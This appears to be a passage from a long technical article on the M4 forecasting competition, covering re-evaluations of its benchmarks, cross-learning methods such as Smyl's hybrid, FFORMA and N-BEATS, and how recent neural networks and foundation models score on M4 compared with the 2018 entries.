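The organisers' neural-network benchmarks were weaker than they needed to be. Löning and Király re-ran eleven of the organisers' twelve methods, all but automatic exponential smoothing, and added Legaki and Koutsouri's Theta. Their results matched the originals exactly for the naive methods and to within about 5% for the statistical ones. But the sMAPE of the plain network fell from about 21.7% to 16.5%, and that of the recurrent network, which reads a series one observation at a time, fell from about 21.2% to 15.1%.

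Löning and Király think the software libraries behind the networks had probably improved since 2018. They also found that the M4 code tested for seasonality differently in Python and R. The 2018 scores of these two networks are therefore unreliable evidence against machine learning. Correcting them changed the margin, but both networks still had a higher sMAPE than Naive2's 13.6%.

Löning and Király then tried standard machine-learning tools neglected in the contest. They cut each series into overlapping windows, trained a model to predict the next value from each window, and forecast the later steps recursively. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an OWA of 0.994 across all of M4, barely better than Naive2. On hourly data it scored 0.493, close to FFORMA's 0.484 and far ahead of Comb and Theta. The difference between the random forest and the top two methods on hourly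 data was not statistically significant, but with only 414 series, this is weak evidence that the three are equally good.

Using a random forest to correct the errors of Legaki and Koutsouri's Theta made its forecasts less accurate on yearly, quarterly and monthly data and only slightly more accurate on daily and hourly data. Letting the program choose the window length usually reduced accuracy too, and raised the forest's hourly OWA from 0.493 to 0.683.

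On the hourly series, ordinary linear regression with the same windows scored 0.501, almost as well as the random forest. Löning and Király count it as machine learning, but a linear regression on a series' own recent values is an autoregression, which statisticians have used for about a century. Card, which won the hourly category, is also built from autoregressions. These methods can all fit the daily cycle freely from many repetitions of it, and this seems to matter more than whether they are classed as statistics or machine learning.

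In the special issue, Tim Januschowski and colleagues at Amazon made the general objection that there is no major methodological difference between machine-learning and statistical forecasting. Petropoulos and Makridakis agreed in their concluding article, calling the division an "artificial distinction". This view is hard to reconcile with M4's best-known finding, which depends on the organisers having sorted the entries into those two groups.

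Löning and Király propose a clearer division, between methods that fit each series separately and methods that learn from many series at once. They consider it unfair to compare the two without noting this difference. Their objection does little to undermine the ranking, because every entrant had all 100,000 series and could have used them together. The division is more useful for explaining the ranking, since the two leading entries both learned across series, while Comb, Theta, and Petropoulos and Svetunkov's median fitted each series separately.

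## How learning across series improved the forecasts

The two best M4 entries both used cross-learning, which means fitting one model, or part of one, to many series so that the forecast for each series draws on data from the others. The winner shared a neural network across thousands of series, while the runner-up, FFORMA, shared only a rule for weighting other methods' forecasts. In 2019, N-BEATS, a neural network with no parameters fitted to individual series, scored better than both.

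### Three ways to handle many series

Suppose the hotel belongs to a chain of 500, each with 120 months of guest numbers. An analyst could fit a separate exponential smoothing model to each hotel. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, call this the local approach. Comb and Theta are local methods, so their forecasts for one M4 series don't depend on the other 99,999.

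The analyst could instead estimate one formula from all 500 hotels and apply it to each hotel's own history. This is the global approach, the purest form of cross-learning. Data from the other hotels affect the formula's coefficients, but once those are estimated, forecasting a hotel requires only that hotel's history.

A multivariate model uses one series as an input for another. For example, a fall in bookings at an airport hotel last month might lower this month's forecast for a hotel in the city centre. This only makes sense for series that influence each other or share a cause. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of a pandemic, where a global model could learn from outbreaks decades apart, even of different diseases, while a multivariate model can only use the current outbreak and whatever influences it. M4 entrants had no dates for the series, so they had little chance to build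 multivariate models, although the Tartu team did use correlations between daily series.

### Why short histories can be enough

M4 series average about 31 observations for yearly data and 92 for quarterly data. Löning and Király give an average of 216 for monthly data. The yearly series are therefore the hardest to model one at a time.

A formula that predicts the next value from the previous 12 has 12 coefficients, but a yearly history of 31 observations supplies only 19 examples for fitting them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman estimate that a single series realistically needs 10 to 100 times as many observations as coefficients. Together, the 23,000 yearly series supply about 440,000 examples, enough to fit even a network with thousands of weights.

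They make the argument precise with two limits on overfitting, meaning how much worse a method does on new data than on the data used to fit it. Let there be $K$ series with $N$ effectively independent observations each, and scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{local}} < \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log|\mathcal{H}_i| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{global}} < \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{J}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

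Here $|\mathcal{H}_i|$ is the number of formulas available to the local method for series $i$, and $|\mathcal{J}|$ is the number available to the global method for the whole collection.

With 23,000 series, 30 observations each, 1,000 candidate formulas and $\delta = 0.05$, the local gap could be as large as 0.34, but the global gap could not exceed 0.003. More series don't help the local method, because each one requires another choice of formula, which could be wrong. The global method chooses one formula for all the series, so it can use a far more complex model. If each local model used two past values, one global model with 46,000 coefficients would have the same limit on its gap.

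These limits describe the worst case, so a better limit doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The derivation also assumes that the series are independent, which M4's are not, so 23,000 of them provide less information than 23,000 independent series would.

Using one formula for every series need not restrict the forecasts. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single function can reproduce any set of local forecasts if its input is the full history of each series. In principle, the history could identify the series, and the function could return the right forecast for it. The proof shows only that such a function exists, and the result doesn't hold if the input is just the last 12 values, because two series that share those values but differ earlier would get the same forecast. Global models therefore tend to need more past values as input than local ones.

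On data from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism contest, local methods fitted the known histories more closely than global models did, but their accuracy fell more on the next, unseen value. The global models' smaller loss of accuracy resembles the effect of damping in Theta and Comb. People chose how strongly those two methods shrink a trend, whereas a global model can learn from thousands of past cases how much of a trend usually continues.

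### The winning hybrid

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes a system that is partly local and partly global. The local part is exponential smoothing. For monthly data it keeps a level $\ell_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each month:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t.$$

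Every monthly series has its own $\alpha$, its own $\beta$ and 12 starting seasonal factors, so 14 numbers in all. The formulas contain no trend, because predicting the trend is the network's job. For the hotel, a forecast takes three steps:

1. Run the smoothing formulas through the history. Suppose they give a level of 1,000 guests in December 2015 and a factor of 1.9 for August.

2. Take a window of recent months, divide each value by the latest level and by its own month's factor, and take the logarithm. If 1,805 guests came in August 2015, the calculation is 1,805 / (1,000 × 1.9) = 0.95, with a logarithm of about −0.05.

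3. Pass the window through the network, which returns 18 numbers, and undo the adjustments. If the number for August 2016 is 0.04, the forecast is $e^{0.04}$ × 1,000 × 1.9, or about 1,980 guests.

Dividing each series by its level puts all series on a similar scale without hiding their growth. Smyl notes that rescaling each series to run from 0 to 1 would make growth from 100 to 110 look like growth from 100 to 200. However, normalising discards information. Across their data sets, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that it cut a global network's MASE by about 5% on average but raised its plain absolute error by 2%. Normalising suited M4 because the contest's error measures don't depend on scale.

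The network is an LSTM. The monthly version has four layers, which use states from 1, 3, 6 and 12 steps earlier, respectively. Smyl trained separate networks for each frequency, so the yearly series did not improve the monthly forecasts.

Training the hybrid adjusts the network's weights and every series' smoothing coefficients together, in small steps that reduce the forecast error. The seasonal adjustment therefore improves along with the forecasts. Forecasters more often remove seasonality beforehand with a separate program, but such programs tend to be least reliable at the end of a series, which matters most for the forecast.

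The error that training reduces is the pinball loss:

$$L = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y,\\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y.\end{cases}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. If $\tau$ is 0.45, a forecast that is 100 too low adds 45 to the loss and one that is 100 too high adds 55, which pushes the forecasts down. Smyl had noticed in his tests that the forecasts were too high, so he set $\tau$ between 0.45 and 0.49 for every frequency except yearly. He suspects that the logarithms caused the bias. This is doubtful, because a loss based on absolute errors is minimized by the median, and taking logarithms does not change which value is the median.

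He also added a penalty for a jagged level, because when seasonality remained in the level, the network fitted that instead of the trend. He thinks it conceivable that he would not have won without it.

Smyl's final forecasts are averages at several levels. He averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes of each training run, and then across up to nine runs with different random starting weights. For monthly and quarterly data, each run split the series into two random halves and trained a separate network on each. For the other frequencies, he trained several networks at once, usually five. Each network started with a random selection of series, and the program then repeatedly reassigned every series to the networks that predicted it best. Smyl averaged those networks' forecasts for the series.

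It is hard to say how much of the win came from cross-learning, because the paper has no version of the system in which each series has its own network. Smyl reports that on the older M3 data his statistical models beat his neural networks in every category. Those networks used a separate program for the seasonal adjustment, which suggests that building the smoothing into the network also mattered a great deal.

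He also found that the poor results on daily and weekly data were at least partly due to training stopping while the smoothing coefficients were still changing. Tripling the size of the coefficients' training steps after the contest brought the accuracy up to the level of the best benchmarks.

### FFORMA

FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) shares much less information across series. Nine standard methods, including exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, forecast each series separately, and only the weights for averaging their forecasts are learned across series.

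*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes a method with two phases. In the training phase, the program withholds the end of each history, forecasts it with all nine methods and records their errors. It also summarises the rest of the history as a list of features, such as its length and the strength of its trend and seasonality. It then learns which methods tend to do well on series with particular features. In the second phase, it calculates the features of the series to be forecast, uses them to weight the nine methods and takes the weighted average of their forecasts.

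According to Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, FFORMA used 42 features and a program called XGBoost to learn the weights. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about a series, such as whether its seasonality is strong or its history longer than 50 observations, and each new tree corrects the total of the earlier ones. The trees give each method $m$ a score $p_m$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

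$$w_m = \frac{e^{p_m}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_m w_m E_m.$$

$E_m$ is method $m$'s error on the withheld observations. Suppose three methods have errors of 8%, 10% and 12% on a series. If their scores are equal, each has a weight of one third and the loss is 10%. The next trees raise the first method's score and lower the third's. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the weights become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the loss falls to 8.8%.

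This loss takes the size of each method's errors into account, whereas training a program only to pick the best method would penalize a close second as much as a very poor forecast. But the loss averages the methods' errors instead of measuring the error of the averaged forecast, so it doesn't account for errors that cancel out. Minimizing it fully would put all the weight on the one method that does best on similar series. The trees stop well short of that, leaving the weights spread out enough for some errors to cancel anyway.

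Learned weights seem to have helped only a little. FFORMA's OWA was 0.003 below that of Pawlikowski and colleagues, who set their weights without features, and 0.010 below that of the plain median of four programs. The three also combined different methods, so not all of this small lead is due to cross-learning.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) report in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* that FFORMA's prediction intervals, which placed second, were an equal-weight average of the limits from the naive, seasonal naive and Theta methods. Learning across series therefore did not contribute to these intervals.

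Short histories are also a problem for a method that depends on features. The shortest quarterly history covers four years, so any estimate of its seasonal strength is rough. Li and colleagues describe a later alternative that measures how much the candidate forecasts differ, which the program can calculate however short the history is.

### N-BEATS

After the contest, the organisers argued that forecasters should pursue hybrids and combinations. In *N-BEATS*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) set out to challenge this view with a network that has no smoothing formulas, separate seasonal adjustment or coefficients for individual series.

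N-BEATS is a chain of blocks. The first block receives a window of recent observations, between two and seven forecast horizons long, which is 36 to 126 months for monthly data. It produces a forecast and also a "backcast", its approximation of the window itself. The network subtracts the backcast from the window and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts:

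$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat x_\ell, \qquad \hat y = \sum_\ell \hat y_\ell.$$

For the hotel, the first block might pick up the level and growth and forecast 1,080 guests for August 2016. Subtracting its backcast leaves mostly the seasonal swings. The second block might extend these and add 870 guests, for a total of 1,950.

In the generic version, 30 blocks learn for themselves which shapes to use. In the interpretable version, three trend blocks come first and three seasonal blocks follow. If $t$ runs from 0 towards 1 over the forecast horizon, they can only produce curves of the form

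$$\hat y^{\text{trend}} = \sum_{i=0}^{p}\theta_i t^i, \qquad \hat y^{\text{season}} = \sum_{i}\big(a_i\cos 2\pi i t + b_i \sin 2\pi i t\big),$$

where $p$ is 2 or 3. The blocks calculate the coefficients from the window, so these differ from series to series although the network's weights do not.

Despite their name, the seasonal blocks have no 12-month wave when the horizon is 18 months. Their waves have periods of 18, 9 and 6 months and shorter, and there are enough of them to produce almost any 18-step path, including a trend. In tests on withheld data, the sMAPE was 11.19 with two seasonal blocks and no trend block, 11.57 with two trend blocks, and 11.04 with one of each.

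Each training step uses 1,024 randomly chosen series of one frequency, with a random forecast origin in each. For yearly, quarterly and monthly data, the origin lies within the last one and a half horizons of the history, so the network learns mainly from recent behaviour. For the monthly hotel series, that is the last 27 months.

Oreshkin and colleagues give these OWA scores:

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily and hourly | All series |
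|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.914 | 0.838 |
| Winning hybrid | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.797 |
| N-BEATS, interpretable | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| N-BEATS, both together | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.795 |

The best version of N-BEATS improved on the winner by about 3%, more than the winner's own lead over FFORMA. But it was less accurate than the winner on the 10,975 monthly micro series, where its sMAPE was 0.34 points higher, a gap about ten times its standard error. The N-BEATS team chose their settings on withheld parts of the published histories, but they worked after the outcomes were public, so their score of 0.795 is not a contest result.

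The first two N-BEATS rows in the table are each based on the median forecast of 180 networks, one for each combination of three error measures, six window lengths and ten random starts. With only 18 networks, the generic version's OWA is 0.803 and the interpretable version's is 0.800, so a tenth of the networks is enough to keep most of the lead over the winner. These results do not show how well a single network would forecast. Training one network for all of M4 takes between 30 minutes and 2 hours, so training all 180 on one graphics processor would take 4 to 15 days.

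Oreshkin and colleagues also tested the design with features removed, keeping the number of weights the same and averaging 18 networks each time. When every block received the original window instead of the remainder, the generic version's OWA rose from 0.803 to 0.822, about level with the winner. When only the last block's forecast was used, the OWA was 0.811. Removing both features left an ordinary deep network, which scored 1.030, worse than Naive2. That network was trained on the same series and used the same amount of averaging, so cross-learning evidently needs a suitable architecture to be useful.

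### How many series, and how similar

If cross-learning works by supplying more data, adding series to a model should help until the model is too simple to use them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman randomly split M4's 48,000 monthly series into ten groups and fitted a linear autoregression to each group. The ten models were more accurate than a single one fitted to all 48,000 series, although each had only a tenth of the data. Because the split was random, the series within each group were no more alike than those in the full set. The single model was less accurate because it had too few coefficients to make use of all the data.

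Slightly more flexible formulas did very well on yearly data. One with 24 coefficients, covering the last 12 values and their squares, forecast all 23,000 series with a MASE of 3.01, which would have placed second in the contest on that measure.

To test similarity, Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all 100,000 series regardless of frequency and forecast one step ahead. The global models saw only the last 12 values:

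| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA, each series alone | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing, each series alone | 0.764 |
| Theta, each series alone | 0.775 |
| One linear model for everything | 0.928 |
| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| One deep network for everything | 0.815 |
| One deep network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One deep network for everything, with features | 0.760 |

Mixing frequencies clearly made the forecasts worse, because twelve monthly values can look just like twelve yearly ones and still continue differently. But separate groups were unnecessary once the network also received the frequency and other features of each series. Similarity between series seems to matter mostly when the model's inputs don't distinguish different kinds of series. The best network beat ARIMA by only 0.3%, so cross-learning alone gave little advantage with such a short window.

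A longer memory helped on most data sets. On M3's 1,428 monthly series, a global linear model stayed well behind the local methods while its memory was limited by the shortest series. It overtook them only when Montero-Manso and Hyndman lengthened its memory and dropped the series that were too short for it. They did the same with M4's quarterly and monthly data, so those gains apply to the longer series.

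Montero-Manso and Hyndman also disagree with Smyl about seasonality. Smyl argues that networks could not learn M4's seasonal patterns effectively because the patterns varied and the series had no dates. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that even global linear models picked up monthly and quarterly patterns unaided, and they suspect that earlier networks were too simple or had too little memory. The results of N-BEATS support their view, since it beat Smyl's hybrid on monthly data without seasonal adjustment, using input windows of at least three years.

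Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods*, compared several cross-learning networks with traditional series-by-series models on the M4 monthly data. The team, which included three of M4's organisers, cautiously called cross-learning a promising alternative, at least with a strategy suited to large and diverse collections. Their conclusion is consistent with the failure of the plain deep network.

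More recent work on other datasets also suggests that learning across series helps. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2026 study of language models as forecasters, errors fell steadily as the amount of training data from several collections grew. Training on several collections also usually beat training on one, but in one of the two set-ups it made forecasts worse at three of four horizons for a set of hourly readings from electricity transformers.

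### Forecasting series the model has never seen

A global model uses the same coefficients for every series, so it can also forecast series it was not trained on. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted linear models separately to M1, M3, M4 and the tourism data, and found that the coefficients for each frequency were very similar across the datasets, which suggests that this might work.

In *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2020) trained the N-BEATS network on one large collection, either M4 or 290,000 series from the economic database FRED, and then used it to forecast other collections without changing its weights. They report that it was at least as accurate as standard statistical models fitted to the new data. This was an early form of zero-shot forecasting, which foundation models later developed much further.

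A network trained on other series is useful to a company with too little data to train its own. If the hotel were not in M4, its owner could still feed the last 36 months into a network trained on M4's monthly series and get forecasts for the next 18. Oreshkin and colleagues call forecasting "zero-shot" when the new series has too few observations to train a network on. The term usually covers any series the model has not trained on, however long.

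"Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting" uses two loops to explain how N-BEATS, a neural network, can forecast series it was not trained on. In the outer loop, training on thousands of series sets the network's weights. In the inner loop, the trained network takes in a window of one series. Each block calculates coefficients for that window, subtracts the part it can fit and passes the remainder to the next block. The inner loop resembles fitting a small model to the new series, except that the network learned the fitting procedure from data. Exponential smoothing has only the inner loop because people designed its fitting rules.

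Oreshkin and colleagues also report success when a network forecast data very different from its training data, such as hourly electricity demand after training on monthly economic series, once they had adjusted the time scale. The network could hardly have learned anything about electricity from economic statistics, so it more likely learned general skills, such as how to continue a wave or when to let a trend fade.

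The training series can also be simulated. Wang and colleagues trained a method related to FFORMA on 80,000 simulated series and then forecast M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly data. Their results were competitive with the top entries, though they warn that, unlike the entrants, they had access to the test data. The approach depends on the simulated series covering the same range of features as the real ones. A method trained only on smooth, strongly seasonal series would have learned little that applies to an erratic one.

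## How M4 is used as a benchmark now

Most researchers who use M4 today are testing neural networks. Some train a network on the published histories, as the 2018 entrants did, and report its OWA. Others take a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of series, and have it forecast M4 without further training.

### The deep-learning protocol

Papers on new forecasting networks usually test them mainly on horizons of 96 to 720 steps and add M4 as the "short-term" test. The usual M4 procedure comes from TimesNet, a 2023 network that folds a series into a two-dimensional grid so that successive cycles line up, and from the Time-Series-Library, the code collection that developed around it. *Beyond Holistic Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the library one of the most popular for time series analysis. It supplies the data, settings and scoring code,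 which probably explains why so many papers test on M4 in the same way.

Liu and colleagues, whose DRAFTS method separates noise from useful patterns, describe the procedure in detail:

1. Train a separate network for each of the six frequencies.
2. Let the network see an input window of twice the forecast horizon.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce sMAPE. Hold back the last part of each published history, as long as the horizon, and stop training when the forecasts for it no longer improve.
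4. Forecast the official test period and combine the results for all six frequencies into one OWA.

| Frequency | Input window | Horizon | Window plus horizon | Shortest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 12 | 6 | 18 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 16 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Monthly | 36 | 18 | 54 | 42 |
| Weekly | 26 | 13 | 39 | 80 |
| Daily | 28 | 14 | 42 | 93 |
| Hourly | 96 | 48 | 144 | 700 |

A complete training example needs a full input window and all the values to be forecast from it. Some yearly, quarterly and monthly histories are too short to provide even one, so a program has to pad them or leave them out of training.

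For the hotel, the network's input would be the 36 months from January 2013 to December 2015. The seven earlier years could influence the forecast only as training examples. By contrast, the 2018 winner's smoothing formulas ran through the whole history, and N-BEATS used windows of up to seven horizons. The hourly window of 96 observations covers four days, so it cannot show a weekly cycle.

The short input windows are a convention, and the same networks often use much longer ones in other tests. The two language-model papers discussed below both use 512 observations in their long-horizon tests. Liang and colleagues test window length and the error measure used in training as design choices, whereas the M4 protocol fixes both.

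A network trained on sMAPE can also learn to forecast high, because sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. This does little to improve the network's MASE, which makes up the other half of the OWA.

### Recent scores beside those of 2018

Three papers from 2026 use this protocol. Shang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Hypergraph Meets LLMs*, summarise each series at several time scales and feed these summaries into LLaMA-7B, a language model whose seven billion weights they leave unchanged. They add text prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and include some "emotional blackmail" meant to focus the model on the task. Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, use GPT-2, a much smaller language model, and try to stop it from relying on the same few learned prompts. Liu and colleagues add DRAFTS to six existing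 networks.

The best average in each paper compares with the older results as follows:

| Method | Year of result | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, both versions together | 2019 | 0.795 |
| Smyl, M4 winner | 2018 | 0.821 |
| Best in Shang and colleagues: their own method | 2026 | 0.837 |
| FFORMA, second in M4 | 2018 | 0.838 |
| Median of four statistical programs, sixth in M4 | 2018 | 0.848 |
| Best in Liu and colleagues: PatchTST with DRAFTS | 2026 | 0.890 |
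| Best in Ji and colleagues: S²IP-LLM, an earlier method | 2026 | 0.894 |
| Theta benchmark | 2018 | 0.897 |
| Comb benchmark | 2018 | 0.898 |

None of the three would have won M4. Shang and colleagues' method would have come second, 0.001 ahead of FFORMA. The other two are barely better than the Theta benchmark.

"Best" in these papers therefore means best among recent neural networks. Their tables of average scores don't include Theta, Comb or any M4 contest entry. Shang and colleagues describe their results across 27 data sets as state of the art, and a reader who doesn't know the 0.821 figure could easily mistake their M4 score for a record.

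The comparison is fair only if everyone calculates OWA the same way, and they nearly always do. Dividing a method's average sMAPE and MASE by Naive2's official 13.56 and 1.912, then averaging the two ratios, reproduces the printed OWA to within about 0.001 in 30 of the 32 rows in the three papers.

One of the two exceptions is Ji and colleagues' own method. They print an OWA of 0.899, but its sMAPE of 12.218 and MASE of 1.678 give 0.889. If those two error figures are right, the method is more accurate than its printed OWA suggests and is the best in their table. The other exception is S²IP-LLM in Shang and colleagues' table, where the printed OWA is 0.857 and the recalculated one is 0.865. Neither correction brings a method close to the 2018 winner.

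### The same network with different scores

A bigger problem is that the same network can have very different scores in different papers:

| Network | Liu and colleagues | Shang and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.895 | 0.869 | 0.934 |
| iTransformer | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.959 |
| DLinear | – | 1.051 | 0.901 |
| OFA, also called FPT | – | 0.940 | 0.900 |
| Time-LLM | – | 0.913 | 0.907 |

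DLinear is a simple model that splits a series into a trend and a remainder and applies a linear formula to each. It does worse than Naive2 in one paper, but in another it does better than PatchTST and iTransformer, two much more complicated networks. PatchTST's scores in the two papers differ by 0.065, which is more than the gap between the M4 winner and Card in ninth place.

Shang and colleagues also list N-BEATS at 0.896, compared with 0.795 in its original paper. The original result combined hundreds of networks, so a single network with a short window would probably do worse, but combining just 18 networks already gave about 0.80. Something in the newer set-up makes the forecasts much less accurate, and the published averages don't show what it is.

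Ji and colleagues ran all their baselines in one framework and warn that the results may differ from those in the original papers. Using one framework keeps the comparison within their table consistent, but it doesn't ensure that each baseline performs as well as it could. The 2018 forecasts avoid this problem because anyone can download and rescore them.

Liu and colleagues test whether adding DRAFTS improves a given network, a narrower question that suits M4 better. They keep the data, settings and random seed the same with and without DRAFTS. DRAFTS lowered the OWA of all six networks, by 0.3% to 2.1%. The two most accurate networks, PatchTST and iTransformer, improved least, by 0.6% and 0.3%. The evidence that these two improved at all is weak, because Liu and colleagues trained each version only once and advise caution about differences below 1%.

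Their scores by frequency also show where the newer networks fall behind:

| Frequency | PatchTST with DRAFTS | Best of the 12 versions tested | Smyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.817 | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Quarterly | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.847 |
| Monthly | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| Weekly | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.851 |
| Daily | 1.063 | 1.028 | 1.046 |
| Hourly | 0.952 | 0.841 | 0.440 |

The hourly results are very poor. In Löning and Király's tests, ordinary linear regression scored 0.501 on the same series. The four-day window may partly explain the poor results, but developers have little reason to investigate because hourly series hardly affect the overall average.

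On daily data, all 12 versions were less accurate than repeating the last value. DRAFTS made four of the six networks less accurate there, although it improved every network's overall average.

### How a foundation model makes a forecast

A foundation model has one set of weights for all frequencies, and the user doesn't train it on the series to be forecast. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, is a recent example. It has about 330 million weights, and its training data contain more than a trillion observations, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and simulated series. *Foundation or Formula?* describes how it works. For the hotel's 120 months, the steps are:

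1. Rescale the history. In its simplest form, this means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If these are 1,000 and 350 guests, an August with 1,900 guests becomes 900/350, or about 2.57. The model also removes a straight line from series with a strong trend.

2. Cut the history into patches of 32 observations. The hotel's 120 months fill three patches and most of a fourth. The program fills the gap at the start with zeros and marks them so that the network ignores them.

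3. Turn each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers, called a token.

4. Pass the tokens through 20 layers. Many of these layers use attention, which updates each token with a weighted mix of itself and earlier tokens. The weights depend on the tokens' contents, so a summer peak several years ago can affect the forecast. Other layers connect different series when the user supplies more than one.

5. Produce the forecast. The network returns 64 future steps at once, of which the hotel needs the first 18. For each step it gives nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The middle one is the point forecast. If it is 2.6 for August 2016, undoing the scaling gives 2.6 × 350 + 1,000 = 1,910 guests.

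In the study, TimesFM-3 received no indication that the data were monthly, so it had to detect the yearly cycle from the numbers alone. Supplying the position in the 12-month cycle for simulated seasonal series made the forecasts less accurate in seven of eight cases.

The model predicts no percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th, so its widest interval is 80% and it cannot produce the 95% intervals used in M4.

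Chronos, an earlier foundation model from Amazon, works more like a language model. It rounds each rescaled value to one of a fixed set of levels and treats these levels as words. It then predicts the probability of each possible next "word", and a series of these predictions gives a range of possible futures.

*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines zero-shot forecasting as forecasting each series from its own history alone, with fixed model weights and no overlap between training and test data. Many published "zero-shot" results come from models whose training data does overlap with the test data.

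Shang and colleagues use the term to mean training on one contest's data and forecasting another's. Trained only on M3, their method had an sMAPE of 12.97 on M4, which is better than Naive2's 13.56 but worse than the Theta benchmark's 12.31.

### M4 within larger collections

Developers of foundation models often report one score averaged over a collection of data sets. M4's influence on that score depends on how they calculate the average.

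Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues use two collections. The first, which they call the M-series, contains data from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism contest. They weight each data set by its size, so M4, with about 95% of the series, largely determines the result. The second is GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 23 data sets from seven domains, including M4's monthly data. A model's GIFT-Eval score is the geometric mean, across data sets, of its error divided by the error of a seasonal naive forecast. M4's 48,000 monthly series therefore count no more than a much smaller data set.

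The two collections produce very different rankings:

| Method | M-series, MASE | GIFT-Eval, MASE relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.843 | 1.074 |
| N-BEATS trained on simulated series | 0.869 | 0.849 |
| PatchTST trained on simulated series | 0.877 | 0.837 |
| Chronos-Base | 0.878 | 0.870 |
| TimesFM, an early version | 0.930 | 1.077 |
| MOIRAI-Large | 1.027 | 0.874 |

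Automatic ARIMA has the lowest MASE of all the methods on the M-series but does worse than a seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval. The M-series figures are far below the official M4 scores, where the winner's MASE was 1.536, so they must have been calculated differently and the two sets are not comparable.

The ranking changes with the error measure too. A PatchTST network trained on each data set's own histories had the worst M-series MASE, 1.613, but the best scaled CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution.

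Oreshkin and colleagues trained their networks on about a billion artificial series and no real ones. Their program generates series from seasonal ARIMA models, combines pairs of them to create double seasonal patterns, and adds bursts of noise. On GIFT-Eval, the networks beat automatic ARIMA, which fits the same kind of model to each series. On the M-series, automatic ARIMA had a slightly lower MASE.

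The team attributes this to the M-series being relatively short, regular and not very noisy. One of their experiments supports this explanation. Leaving the bursts of noise out of the artificial data lowered PatchTST's M-series MASE from 0.922 to 0.861 after 250,000 training steps, but worsened its GIFT-Eval results. Training for twice as many steps with the noise included lowered the M-series MASE to 0.877. A developer who tuned a simulator on M4 alone might therefore leave out the noise that helps on messier data.

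The same team uses M4's monthly data to check whether simulated series look realistic. They plotted 48,000 M4 windows, each 60 months long, and 384,000 simulated windows of the same length on a two-dimensional map. The simulated windows covered the main seasonal patterns in the real data. The M4 windows least like the simulations mostly contained sudden changes in level or isolated spikes.

*Foundation or Formula?* includes a similar check, with less encouraging results. Simulations from nine types of process with fixed settings resembled 48.5% of a sample of M4 monthly series, and varying the settings raised this to 75.8%. But similarity did not help in practice with choosing a method. The researchers used the ten most similar simulated series to predict TimesFM-3's advantage over automatic ARIMA on each M4 series, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual advantage.

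### Foundation models against the original entries

*Foundation or Formula?* (October 2026) is especially useful because its comparison includes the published forecasts of the ten best M4 entries. It uses a random sample of 1,000 monthly series with at least 120 historical observations each. Each foundation model received the full history and forecast the official 18-month test period. The paper calculates OWA relative to the official Naive2 forecasts for the same series.

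| Method | OWA | sMAPE | MASE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 | 7.82 | 0.889 | 9.85 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 0.841 | 7.88 | 0.902 | 10.06 |
| Smyl | 0.848 | 7.98 | 0.907 | 10.72 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 0.849 | 7.95 | 0.912 | 10.38 |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 8.04 | 0.916 | 10.77 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 0.858 | 8.09 | 0.916 | 10.46 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 8.11 | 0.917 | 10.69 |
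| Fiorucci and Louzada | 0.860 | 8.09 | 0.920 | 10.50 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 8.05 | 0.929 | 10.69 |
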